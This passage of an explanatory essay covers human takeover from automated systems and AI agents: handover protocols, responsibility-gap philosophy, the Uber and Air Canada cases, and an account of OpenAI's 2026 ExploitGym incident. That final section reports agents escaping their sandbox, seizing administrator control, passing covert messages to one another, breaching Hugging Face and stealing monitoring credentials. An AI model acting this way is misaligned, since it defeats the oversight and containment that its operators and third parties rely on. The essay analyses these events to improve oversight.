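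A calculation with invented numbers shows how such a backlog forms. Suppose 20 employees each need two minutes to answer a request, so together they can answer ten a minute. Normally, five requests arrive each minute, which keeps half the staff busy. Then the lights go out, and 25 requests arrive each minute for 30 minutes. The queue grows by 25 − 10 = 15 a minute and reaches 450. A car that sends a request at the end of the half hour waits 450 ÷ 10 = 45 minutes. Requests then fall back to five a minute, so the queue shrinks by five a minute and takes another 90 minutes to clear.

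More staff would help, at a price:

| Staff on duty | Requests answered per minute | Longest queue | Longest wait | Time to clear the queue after the surge | Staff idle on a normal day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 450 | 45 minutes | 90 minutes | 10 |
| 30 | 15 | 300 | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 |
| 40 | 20 | 150 | 7.5 minutes | 10 minutes | 30 |
| 50 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The figures leave out random variation and the extra requests from cars stuck behind other waiting cars, so a real queue could be worse. The surge overwhelms the staff because the requests have a common cause. If each car needed help independently, a company with enough cars could predict the number of requests per minute fairly well.

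When many agents stop for the same reason, one instruction can sometimes serve them all. After the power cut, Waymo said it would give its cars more information about regional outages so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. One message to the whole fleet can then replace hundreds of individual replies. Similarly, if a bank's systems fail and 40 of a company's agents stop to ask what to do, someone can tell all 40 to wait. But staff would still have to check any unconfirmed payments one by one, because each may have a different outcome.

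AI companies could face the same problem when they review what their own agents have done. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) calculate that people would need 100 weeks to review 5,000 alerts from an incident if they could review only about 50 a week, roughly the rate at which people at Anthropic review flagged transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a company could work faster in an emergency, but think it still might not keep up.

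### Structured handovers between doctors

In the examples so far, people took over from a machine with little or no briefing. Handovers between hospital doctors show how much a good briefing can help. When one doctor's shift ends, another takes over the patients, and forgetting to mention an allergy or test result can cause serious harm.

Amy Starmer and colleagues (2014) studied a handover programme called I-PASS among trainee doctors on children's wards at nine North American hospitals. The letters stand for the parts of a handover:

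- **Illness severity:** how sick the patient is
- **Patient summary:** what has happened and the plan for treatment
- **Action list:** what still needs doing, and who will do it
- **Situation awareness and contingency planning:** what might go wrong and what to do then
- **Synthesis by receiver:** the incoming doctor repeats the main points and asks questions

The programme also included training, a standard written document, and senior doctors who observed handovers and gave feedback. The researchers counted errors during 10,740 admissions, in six months before the programme and six months after it. Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable injuries from treatment fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient in both periods, so longer handovers don't explain the improvement.

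The study compared the same hospitals before and after the programme, without a control group or random assignment, so other improvements could account for some of the change. Unpreventable injuries barely changed, which is some evidence against a general change in how sick the patients were, since that should have affected those injuries too. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The hospitals introduced every part of the programme together, so the study can't separate the effect of repeating back from that of the written document or the feedback.

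I-PASS would still make a good template for the payment agent. The outgoing engineer could tell the clerk that fraud is possible, that 120 payments went through, that somebody needs to ring the bank about 15, and that nobody should resend those 15 until the bank answers. The clerk would then repeat this in her own words. If she says "so I'll resend the 15", the engineer can correct her before she pays anyone twice.

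The template assumes that someone reliable can give the briefing. A doctor going off duty knows the patients and can answer questions. An agent can write a good summary if it pauses at a planned point, but one stopped mid-step may write none, and one that has been behaving oddly may leave things out. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which AI agents had covert instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. The trial was about research decisions, not handovers, but it is a good reason to check an agent's summary against the bank's records.

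### What carries over to software agents

The clerk has some large advantages over a pilot. Much of the agent's work doesn't change while she reads, and if the product keeps good logs, she can look up each step it took. An unpaid invoice can usually wait until tomorrow. Agents already wait routinely. Anthropic has reported that its staff's Claude sessions are idle around 80% of the time, waiting for a person to respond. In this kind of work, a realistic estimate of how long it will take to understand the situation matters much more than ten seconds' warning.

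Understanding what an agent has done can take hours. *Atlas* (2026), a study of how people make sense of long agent runs, includes interviews with 12 researchers and research engineers who used coding agents daily or almost daily. Their runs lasted from under 30 minutes to more than 19 hours. One researcher, whose runs typically took between 30 minutes and four hours, needed one to two hours to understand the results. Another needed up to three hours for runs of one to four hours.

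So understanding what an agent did can take about as long as the agent took to do it. These times are estimates by the specialists themselves, who chose the tasks and mostly wanted to know what the results meant for their research. A deputy taking over an unfamiliar job could need longer. But much of the payment agent's work is repetitive, and a clerk who knew which 15 payments to check might be ready to act in a few minutes.

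Better displays can help people find out faster what an agent has done. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about two agent runs, using a new interface for one and an existing dashboard for the other. With the new interface, they found what the agent had produced 74 seconds faster per question and worked out where its time had gone 59 seconds faster. The sample was very small, and deciding whether to keep a file is harder than finding it.

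Supervising several agents makes takeover harder, which these figures don't capture. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes an interface for running several coding agents at once. Fourteen of 16 participants finished all six assigned jobs with it, and eight of 16 did in the comparison condition, so good tools can help people get more done with several agents. But if one fault stopped six agents and their supervisor needed an hour to understand each, she would not start on the last until five hours later. If only one stopped, the other five would work unwatched while she read its history, unless she paused them too.

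No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have stopped an agent partway through a task and measured how well a person finished the work. The closest is *From Review to Reuse* (2026), in which 20 regular users of AI agents followed a recorded run, judged whether the agent had succeeded, and then did a related task. The runs were complete, so nobody had to deal with a half-finished change or an unconfirmed action. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) asks people how they recovered from an agent's failure, or how they would. Their answers can show common tactics, but people may not know what they missed.

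*Omo* (2026) proposes a study that would be a much better test of how well people take over than speed is. Participants will get to know a few small projects and then leave them, first briefly and later overnight. When they return, an agent will have a question for them, have only half fixed a problem or have made a change they didn't expect. To pass, they will have to say what the project was meant to achieve, describe what has changed and give the agent sensible instructions for what to do next. The clerk who promptly resent 15 payments would fail this test. The researchers will record unsafe instructions separately.

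Researchers have gone further in testing AI models as successors. In *Handoff Debt* (2026), one coding agent takes over from another at a chosen point. The second agent receives the original task, the files as the first agent left them, and some version of the record of earlier work. The researchers then measure how much effort the second agent spends rediscovering what the first knew, and whether the finished program passes its tests. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) also keeps the history and the stopping point the same, to compare different successors fairly.

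These results don't apply directly to people, who read far more slowly than models and may know things about the company that aren't in any file. But the same experimental design would work for people too. Researchers could stop a payment agent after the same 135 instructions each time, give half the clerks the raw log and the other half an I-PASS-style briefing, and count duplicate and missed payments. They could also include clerks who had never paid invoices by hand, to see how much skill matters.

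### Do staff keep the knowledge to resume delegated work?

AI companies now delegate so much work to agents that taking it back could be difficult. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, use "handoff" to mean a company's gradual delegation of AI research to agents, which is almost the opposite of a handover. By November 2026, agents had written more than 90% of the code that Anthropic was merging, and OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour.

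If OpenAI's agents stopped for a month, its researchers could not do the same volume of work even if they had kept all their skills, so they would have to choose which projects to continue. It is less clear whether they would understand the projects well enough to choose. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's warning that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand", and OpenAI's warning that people could become unable to oversee research processes they no longer understand.

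These are warnings from the companies, and the Apollo report doesn't measure whether staff could resume the work. Its proposed measures cover how reliably and quickly people catch problems, how independently agents work, and which decisions stay with people. A company could do well on all of them even if nobody on its staff could continue an agent's half-finished experiment.

People at these companies are still involved in the work. Anthropic rates its AI as leading 26% of its AI research and development, but even there people set the overall direction and supervise, correct and approve the results. Endsley and Kaber's experiment suggests this may not be enough when the automation fails, because people who hadn't been carrying out the actions recovered less well. But the participants were doing a short simulated task, and a researcher with years of experience may be able to rebuild the missing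 detail from the code and notes.

A company could find out fairly cheaply how well its staff take over at short notice. It could pause the agents on one project for a week, ask the team to carry on without them, and record what the team had to rediscover, what it got wrong and what it couldn't do at all. The trial would be more informative if the team had no warning, since a team that knew the date could spend the week before reading the logs.

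## Who answers for harm after a handover?

A clerk who hurriedly resends 15 payments can leave her company with a large loss. The company must then try to recover the money, explain the mistake to its auditors and decide whether anyone deserves blame. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether anyone deserves blame when an automated system played a large part in the harm, and courts and prosecutors have had to decide real cases in the meantime.

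### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines would cause some harms for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. The argument has five steps:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it. She has to know the relevant facts and be free to choose between suitable alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so she answers for the results of normal use. The manufacturer answers for defects.
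3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works. The manufacturer can't predict what it will do or fully check what it has learned, and no manual can tell the operator.
4. Supervision often can't make up for this, because the machine works too fast or has information that the supervisor lacks.
5. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of the machine's actions to be responsible for them.

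In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had adjusted its own settings since it was installed. Matthias adds that a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so the mistake isn't necessarily a defect. Society could avoid the responsibility gap by refusing to use such machines, but he doesn't consider that realistic.

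The third step fits today's agents only loosely. The model behind the payment agent normally doesn't change while the agent works, although the agent may save notes that affect its later behaviour. But the provider still can't predict what the agent will do with a particular forged invoice, which is the part of the step that matters most to the argument.

A more serious difficulty is how precisely a person must foresee harm to be responsible for it. Matthias dismisses statistics as an answer because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best doesn't tell anyone what a particular lift will do. But people often deserve blame for risks they could foresee only in general. A haulage company that sends out a lorry with worn brakes doesn't know where they will fail. The finance director can't know that the agent will mishandle invoice 87, but a trial on 1,000 old invoices might show that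 it mishandles about five. If she then puts it to work with nobody checking for such errors, she is knowingly taking a risk.

In a footnote, Matthias partly concedes this by saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. Much of the later criticism expands on that point.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of several responsibility gaps, each with its own causes. Any of these gaps can follow a handover.

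| Gap | What is missing | Example after a handover |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who can fairly take the blame | The bank's website wrongly lists nine payments as rejected. The clerk follows a sensible procedure and sends them again. |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain to one another what they did and why | A supplier asks why the agent held back its invoice. Neither the clerk who took over nor the engineer who stopped the agent can say. |
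| Public accountability | A public body's ability to explain its decisions to citizens | A city stops an agent that was assessing housing claims. The caseworker who takes over can't get the reasons for a refusal from the contractor that built it. |
| Active responsibility | People who know they have a duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to carry it out | The deputy named for takeovers doesn't know she is on the list, or knows but has had no training. |

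The culpability gap, the one Matthias had in mind, is older than AI. Large organisations have long been able to cause harm through many small contributions, none of which would justify much blame. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. AI adds more contributors, such as the model's provider and the suppliers of its data, and makes their combined effect harder to predict.

Organisations can do most about the active responsibility gap, because it exists before anyone suffers harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish people who don't recognise a duty from those who do but lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it. A deputy who has never heard of her role needs someone to tell her, but one who knows about it may need practice, a bank login, or a manager who won't punish her for delaying payments while she checks.

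Closing one gap may leave another open. A complete log would help the clerk explain to the supplier why the agent held the invoice, but being able to explain a problem afterwards doesn't mean anyone could have foreseen it. If a new law made the company pay for every error, the supplier would get its money but might never learn what had happened.

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) goes further, calling the present concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposing two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". A division of this kind would be useful in practice, because better records are needed when no one can find out who was at fault, while jobs need to be assigned differently when the wrong person was put in control.

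### The case against a gap

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts philosophers' views on responsibility gaps into three groups. Some doubt that the gaps exist, some accept them but see little reason for concern, and others think we should be concerned.

Those who doubt that there is a responsibility gap can start from the decision to use the machine. Johannes Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, considers a commander who sends an autonomous weapon into battle. The argument for a gap assumes that she has no control over whether the weapon does unwarranted harm. Himmelreich rejects this and argues that being in command can be enough to make a superior morally responsible. The finance director is in a similar position. She decided whether the agent would run, which accounts it could use and who would be on duty when it stopped, so she had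 considerable control over the risk even though she never saw the 15 payments.

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015), also writing about military robots, add that a person of high enough standing can accept responsibility in advance, in what they call a "blank check". A company could do the same by having a named director sign a statement, before the agent starts work, that she will answer for whatever it does and for any takeover that follows. Nobody would then have to search for a responsible person after an accident.

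Tigard (2020) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology does not create a gap in responsibility. The paper opposes both the pessimists who want to restrict or ban AI systems and the optimists who want to bridge the gap, because both assume the gap exists. Tigard holds that our practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to adapt to new kinds of technology.

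Peter Königs (2022) would be less troubled by a responsibility gap. He argues that those who worry about gaps need to say more clearly when they occur and why they would matter. People already accept that some accidents are nobody's fault. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller give the example of bridges, which occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. They think society can accept such accidents if it has kept the risk, both overall and to each person, as low as the technology allows.

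Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but object that the bridge comparison depends on a settled standard of reasonable care, which engineers have for bridges but nobody has yet agreed on for AI. If engineers alone decide what is technically feasible, they may honestly conclude that they did all anyone could expect, even where an outsider would disagree. For a similar reason, medical negligence law has moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions.

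A signed statement can commit the director to explaining a loss and the company to paying for it, but it can't make her guilty of something she couldn't have prevented. If she signs for 40 agents she has never examined, the people who run them may take less care because they know somebody else will answer for any harm.

### Two minutes of context

Suppose an engineer stops the payment agent because it is behaving oddly. It is 4:58 pm, two minutes before the bank's deadline for same-day payments. The clerk opens a page that lists 15 payments as "unconfirmed", and nobody has mentioned fraud. She resends all 15 before the deadline. The bank had already accepted nine of them, so nine suppliers are paid twice. One of the nine is a fraudster, who disappears with both payments.

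Matthias's conditions help explain why it would be harsh to blame the clerk. She was free to wait, but she didn't know the facts that made waiting the right choice. The provider couldn't have predicted the agent's mistake. Someone may still be responsible, because the second payment to the fraudster came from a human decision made under conditions that other people had created. Anyone planning for a stop could have foreseen one shortly before a deadline, and a line on the page saying "do not resend until the bank answers" would probably have prevented the duplicates.

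The sceptics therefore have the stronger argument in this case. If the head of accounts payable was responsible for preparing for takeovers and neglected it, she deserves much of the blame. If nobody had that job, the blame falls on the managers who approved the agent without assigning it. The clerk would deserve more blame if she had learned in training never to resend an unconfirmed payment and had ignored that rule.

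The sceptics' position is harder to defend if everyone prepared well. Suppose the company trained the clerk, rehearsed the takeover and told her to resend only payments that the bank had rejected. The bank's website then listed nine accepted payments as rejected, because of a fault that no reasonable test would have found. The sceptics can still say that the company accepted the risk, so it must bear the loss and explain it. But nobody acted badly, and an advance promise doesn't change that. Königs could reply that this is nothing to worry about, which seems right when a company has lost money but may not satisfy the family of somebody who has died.

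### The moral crumple zone

The company may well name the clerk in its incident report and give the cause as "human error", whatever the philosophers conclude. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies how people work with automated systems, described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, when a complex system fails, the nearest human takes the blame despite having had only limited control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it.

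One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators mistakenly reduced the emergency cooling, which made the situation worse, but the instruments had misled them. Elish also discusses Air France 447, where the stall warning was similarly misleading.

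The payment agent could mislead the clerk in the same way if it marked an invoice "paid" as soon as it sent the instruction. She might then skip a payment that the bank had rejected. An investigator who looked only at her last action would conclude that she had missed the failed payment.

Elish's case studies don show how often this happens, and the nearest person is sometimes badly at fault. People can also shift blame onto the AI. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) describes "moral outsourcing", in which decision-makers under stress defer their ethical and legal responsibility to an AI system that seems objective. A manager who blames the agent may be avoiding responsibility just as much as one who blames a clerk.

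### Whom people blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues tested how people divide blame. Participants read about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver, who did the driving, and a secondary driver, who could override the primary. Either driver could be a human or a machine.

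In some crashes, the primary driver was on a safe course, but the secondary driver wrongly took over and hit a pedestrian. Only the secondary driver had made a mistake, and participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. In other crashes, the primary driver was heading for a pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to step in, so both had made mistakes. When one of the two was a machine, participants blamed it less than they otherwise would have.

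People treated a human and a machine alike when the takeover was the only mistake, but differently when both had failed. Many real handovers involve failures by both, since a person often has to take over because the system has already gone wrong. In the payment case, the agent paid a fraudster and the clerk paid him again, so her colleagues might blame the agent less than if it alone had failed. Strictly, any blame for the agent's part belongs to the people who built, approved and supervised it, so they would benefit from that leniency.

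Awad and colleagues conclude that juries may put too little pressure on carmakers to fix faulty automation, and suggest that national safety law may have to apply that pressure instead. The experiments used short descriptions of invented crashes, whereas a jury hears days of evidence and instructions from a judge. They also measured whom people blame, which can differ from who is actually at fault.

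### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, was alone inside. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds:

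- **5.6 seconds before the impact.** The system first detected Herzberg. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and did not correctly predict her path. Its design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.
- **1.2 seconds before.** The system registered that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such a situation, to avoid braking hard for false alarms.
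- **0.2 seconds before.** The system sounded an alert and began to slow the car.
- **0.02 seconds before.** Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel, which switched the automated system off. The car was travelling at 39 miles an hour.

Formally, this was a handover that left a person in control at the moment of impact, but she had no time to act. Even the fastest drivers in takeover experiments need several tenths of a second to react.

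In its November 2019 report, the NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had contributed by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing its operators ineffectively and lacking measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The NTSB attributed all three failings to Uber's inadequate safety culture.

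A few months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators in each car to one. Its cameras recorded what operators were doing, but it seldom reviewed the recordings. It also switched off the emergency braking fitted by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, whenever Uber's system was driving. The NTSB also listed as factors that Herzberg crossed away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona's oversight of testing was insufficient.

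The NTSB does not decide who is legally liable. The prosecutor Sheila Polk handled the case because the local county attorney had a possible conflict of interest. In March 2019 she announced that she had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The NTSB published its findings on the company's safety culture eight months later. Uber had already settled with members of Herzberg's family, on terms it did not disclose.

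In 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Police said she had been streaming a television programme, but her lawyers said she had only been listening to it and had been looking at messages on a work device. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. She was the only person to face criminal charges over the crash.

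Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, writing before the operator's plea, thought it too simple to treat her as the person in control. Uber had chosen to test unfinished technology on public roads, and Arizona's authorities had allowed it because they wanted to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci believed that both Uber and the authorities deserved some moral blame and owed Herzberg's relatives and the public an explanation.

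The case partly fits Elish's pattern. Vasquez was partly to blame, because watching the road was her main task and doing it would probably have made a difference. But her inattention was a predictable result of asking one person to watch a car that usually drove itself, and Uber had removed a colleague who might have noticed. Prosecutors could more easily charge the person in the seat than build a case on a series of management decisions. There was no gap in moral responsibility, but of those who shared it, only Vasquez faced criminal consequences.

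### Air Canada's chatbot

Civil courts can make a company pay without identifying a guilty employee. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the site said the airline didn't accept claims after travel. When he applied, an employee admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund.

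Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, finding that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. It ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

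The tribunal found that the company itself had been negligent, so it didn't have to identify a careless programmer or manager. In the payment case, someone who lost money through the agent's error might likewise be able to claim against the company without proving that the engineer, the clerk or the provider was careless. An employer also usually has to pay for harm that its staff negligently cause in the course of their work. An unpaid supplier would have a simpler claim, because the company owes the money under its contract.

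A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot in Moffatt gave information without taking any action. The case also shows why liability alone isn't enough. An award of C$812 compensates one passenger but gives an airline little reason to examine how its staff deal with a chatbot's mistakes. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that some companies can easily afford compensation, and that public criticism may sometimes have more effect.

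### Meaningful human control

The idea of "meaningful human control" is meant to ensure in advance that someone can fairly answer for what a system does. The phrase comes from the political debate about autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) drew on the philosophy of free will to turn the idea into two conditions that designers could aim for.

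The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The system includes the staff and their procedures, so the software doesn't have to recognise every reason itself. If the fraud team has flagged a supplier, either the agent or a clerk should stop payments to that supplier. If the flag sits in a database that neither of them sees, the system fails the condition.

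Tracing requires at least one person in the chain from design to use who understands what the system can and can't do. That person must also recognise that others may rightly hold her responsible for it, and be able to fulfil that role.

Having a human in the loop does not automatically satisfy either condition. The person may be able to affect one part of the process but not the part that matters, or may have too little information to do more than press a button when a light comes on. The clerk with two minutes was in much the same position.

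The tracing condition reveals a fault in her case before any money has moved. The engineer understands the agent but doesn't regard the suppliers' money as his concern. The clerk accepts responsibility for the suppliers but doesn't know how the agent works or what "unconfirmed" means. The condition requires one person to have both the understanding and the sense of responsibility, and neither has both. The company could fix this by teaching the clerk what the agent's status labels mean and authorizing her to hold all payments until she has spoken to the bank.

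The conditions don't specify how much a person has to understand, or whose reasons should take priority when the head of accounts payable wants speed and the auditors want checks. A cynical company could send someone on a half-day course, name her as the responsible person and claim to have met the tracing condition. She would still be a crumple zone, blamed for harm she had little power to prevent. Read strictly, the condition rules this out because it requires real ability, but somebody has to test for that ability.

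### When should responsibility pass?

In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) propose that the developers, the deployers and those who authorised the system's use share responsibility until a person takes over. That person is then responsible for what follows, but only if she has regained a real capacity to decide. If she hasn't, responsibility remains shared.

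Under Britain's rule for self-driving cars, by contrast, the driver's immunity ends with the transition period, whether or not the driver is ready. Margondai and colleagues argue that transferring responsibility unconditionally would be perverse, since a system could erode someone's skills and she could then be blamed for lacking them. They call this a moral crumple zone, citing Elish.

They divide the capacity to decide into attention in the moment and underlying competence. A person can recover her attention within minutes or hours if the AI stops giving her information and she starts thinking for herself. Competence takes practice to build and fades over weeks or years without it. They want AI systems to include a "recovery mechanism" that stops the AI's output at the person's request, gives her a quiet period to think and then returns full authority to her. Fifteen quiet minutes might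 have let the clerk notice that resending was risky, but could not have taught her to recognise a forged invoice.

The proposal is theoretical, and nobody has tested the mechanism as a whole. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which people had to think about a problem before or while seeing an AI's recommendation. They followed wrong advice less often, but found the process harder work and liked it less. Margondai and colleagues say that no method has yet been shown to prevent the long-term loss of skill, and that how to measure the capacity their rule depends on is an open problem.

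The rule also assumes that the person chooses to take control, but the clerk's manager told her to. If she could lose her job for refusing, it seems unfair to treat her acceptance as fully voluntary, however alert she is.

Someone would have to judge whether the clerk was ready, and each candidate has a drawback. The clerk knows how tired she is but may not know what she has missed, and may feel she has to say yes. Her employer knows what training she has had but has an interest in finding her ready, because that moves blame from the company to her. The provider has a similar interest and knows nothing about her. A court would be more independent but would rule months or years later, when the right decision looked obvious.

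Margondai and colleagues propose that regulators require designers to document how a person can regain control of a high-risk system, and require deployers to monitor their operators' abilities over time. Investigators would then ask whether the conditions for a real takeover existed, instead of assuming that the nearest person was at fault. The proposal is sensible, but the people in the office at 4:58 pm would still have to make the decision themselves.

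As a rough check, the outgoing engineer could ask the clerk to repeat back the handover, a step used in the hospital handover programme I-PASS, and record what she says she will do. An investigator could use that record later. The company should have to show that the clerk was ready, because it controls the training, the staffing and the software.

If she failed the check, the payments could wait while somebody found a better-informed colleague, and the company would be responsible for any late fees. A driver at 39 miles an hour doesn't have time to find someone else. When a system can demand a takeover without leaving time for a check, the people who designed and approved it have to establish beforehand that an ordinary operator could manage it. They should keep a large share of the responsibility if the operator can't.

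## What happened when OpenAI stopped and restarted its cyber evaluations in July 2026?

The people deciding about OpenAI's cybersecurity tests in summer 2026 had much more time than the Uber operator or the clerk at 4:58 pm. More than six weeks passed between the first warning and the worst of the damage. In early July, staff paused some tests, restarted them within two days and then had to stop them again.

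The tests, called ExploitGym, measure whether an AI model can find and exploit security weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran them with some safeguards switched off to see everything the models could do. Agents taking the tests escaped their sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August is the fullest account of what staff did. It concentrates on technical lessons, and OpenAI said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. The report refers to people only by function, such as "on-call response staff".

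### The sequence of events

The dates and times below come from OpenAI's report, with times in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Around Tuesday 26 May | An internal team sees agents reaching the internet without permission |
| Saturday 27 June | Responders investigate an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| Saturday 4 July | Agents overload an internal software service, which fails late in the day |
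| Sunday 5 July | After another alert, responders open a security incident and take the service offline |
| Monday 6 July, 01:16 | A rebuilt version of the service comes online |
| Tuesday 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume |
| Wednesday 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| Thursday 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach without knowing who was behind it |
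| Sunday 19 July, 12:03 | An alert flags unusual activity inside OpenAI |
| Sunday 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| Monday 20 July | OpenAI discovers the link to Hugging Face |

All three alerts came at weekends, one of them over the 4 July holiday. The last arrived at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. OpenAI doesn't say where its responders were or how many were working. The NCSC suggests running early experiments in office hours, but that would have been hard here because many of the tests ran for days.

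### Two warnings that didn't stop the tests

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a shared software service as a message board where agents left notes for one another. The team also saw agents accessing the internet without permission. So one team knew about the problem then, though The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concludes more broadly that OpenAI knew. OpenAI doesn't identify the team or say whom the team told. It is also unclear whether anyone had a duty to pass the information on, since OpenAI promised only after the breach to make sure that such sightings by employees are escalated properly.

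On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI doesn't say whom they advised, and it is unclear who made the final decision.

The responders therefore knew that the activity was real and that it went beyond the test. They apparently missed that agents had gained administrator control of the service the day before, which was more serious. Staff found evidence of this only on 5 July. OpenAI doesn't explain the advice, but a likely reason is that people expect a hacking test to set off hacking alerts.

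### The first stop and the restart

On 5 July, once the responders saw signs of an administrator-level break-in, they quickly took the service offline, preserved its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt version running early the next morning, and OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker the same day.

Evaluations resumed on 7 July. The only published description of the decision comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, whose *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that "OpenAI gave approval to restart experiments". OpenAI's own report says only that the work resumed. Neither report, nor the coverage by Axios, Fortune and The Next Web, names the person or team who approved the restart or any conditions they had to meet. The public therefore can't tell whether the approver was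 independent of the researchers who were waiting for results.

Whoever it was could have known that OpenAI had patched the flaw, rebuilt the service and erased the old messages. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at the time that the message board existed, or understand the significance of the agents' communication. OpenAI's responders had identified the board eight days before the service went offline, and another team had seen it a month before that, but the information hadn't reached the people who needed it. This was a failed handover between people, much like Priya's message to Tom, except that the incoming leaders may not have known there was anything to ask about.

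Erasing the message board didn't change the models. The model that later did most of the damage had been in training while agents could use the board and access the internet. In *What Happened*, thezvi criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the server and patching one flaw while continuing to train the same models.

The agents soon gained outside access again. The first runs in METR's data began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and OpenAI records outside access about three hours later, at 00:06 on 8 July. The agents used a different route from the one OpenAI had closed. The repair seems to have blocked the old route, since three attempts to reach outside addresses had failed on 6 July.

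According to METR, the restart involved at least tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for several days. OpenAI could have started with a few hundred agents for one day and had someone watch their connections. A trial that small might still have missed the problem, because only about 1,200 agents used the new message board. But far fewer agents would have been running while staff checked whether the repair had worked.

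### The breach and the second stop

Nobody at OpenAI made a decision about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, because nobody there knew about it. As Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the tests. This was partly because OpenAI had software that checked models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour but had chosen to use it mainly on agents that wrote code for its staff, not on research tests.

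At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, during the attack, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. METR thinks an outside process ended them but doesn't know what it was. The stop greatly reduced the activity, and Hugging Face ended the rest on 13 July by shutting out the remaining agents. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected.

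The alert at 12:03 on 19 July concerned OpenAI's internal systems, which agents were by then also attacking. By 14:43 the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert.

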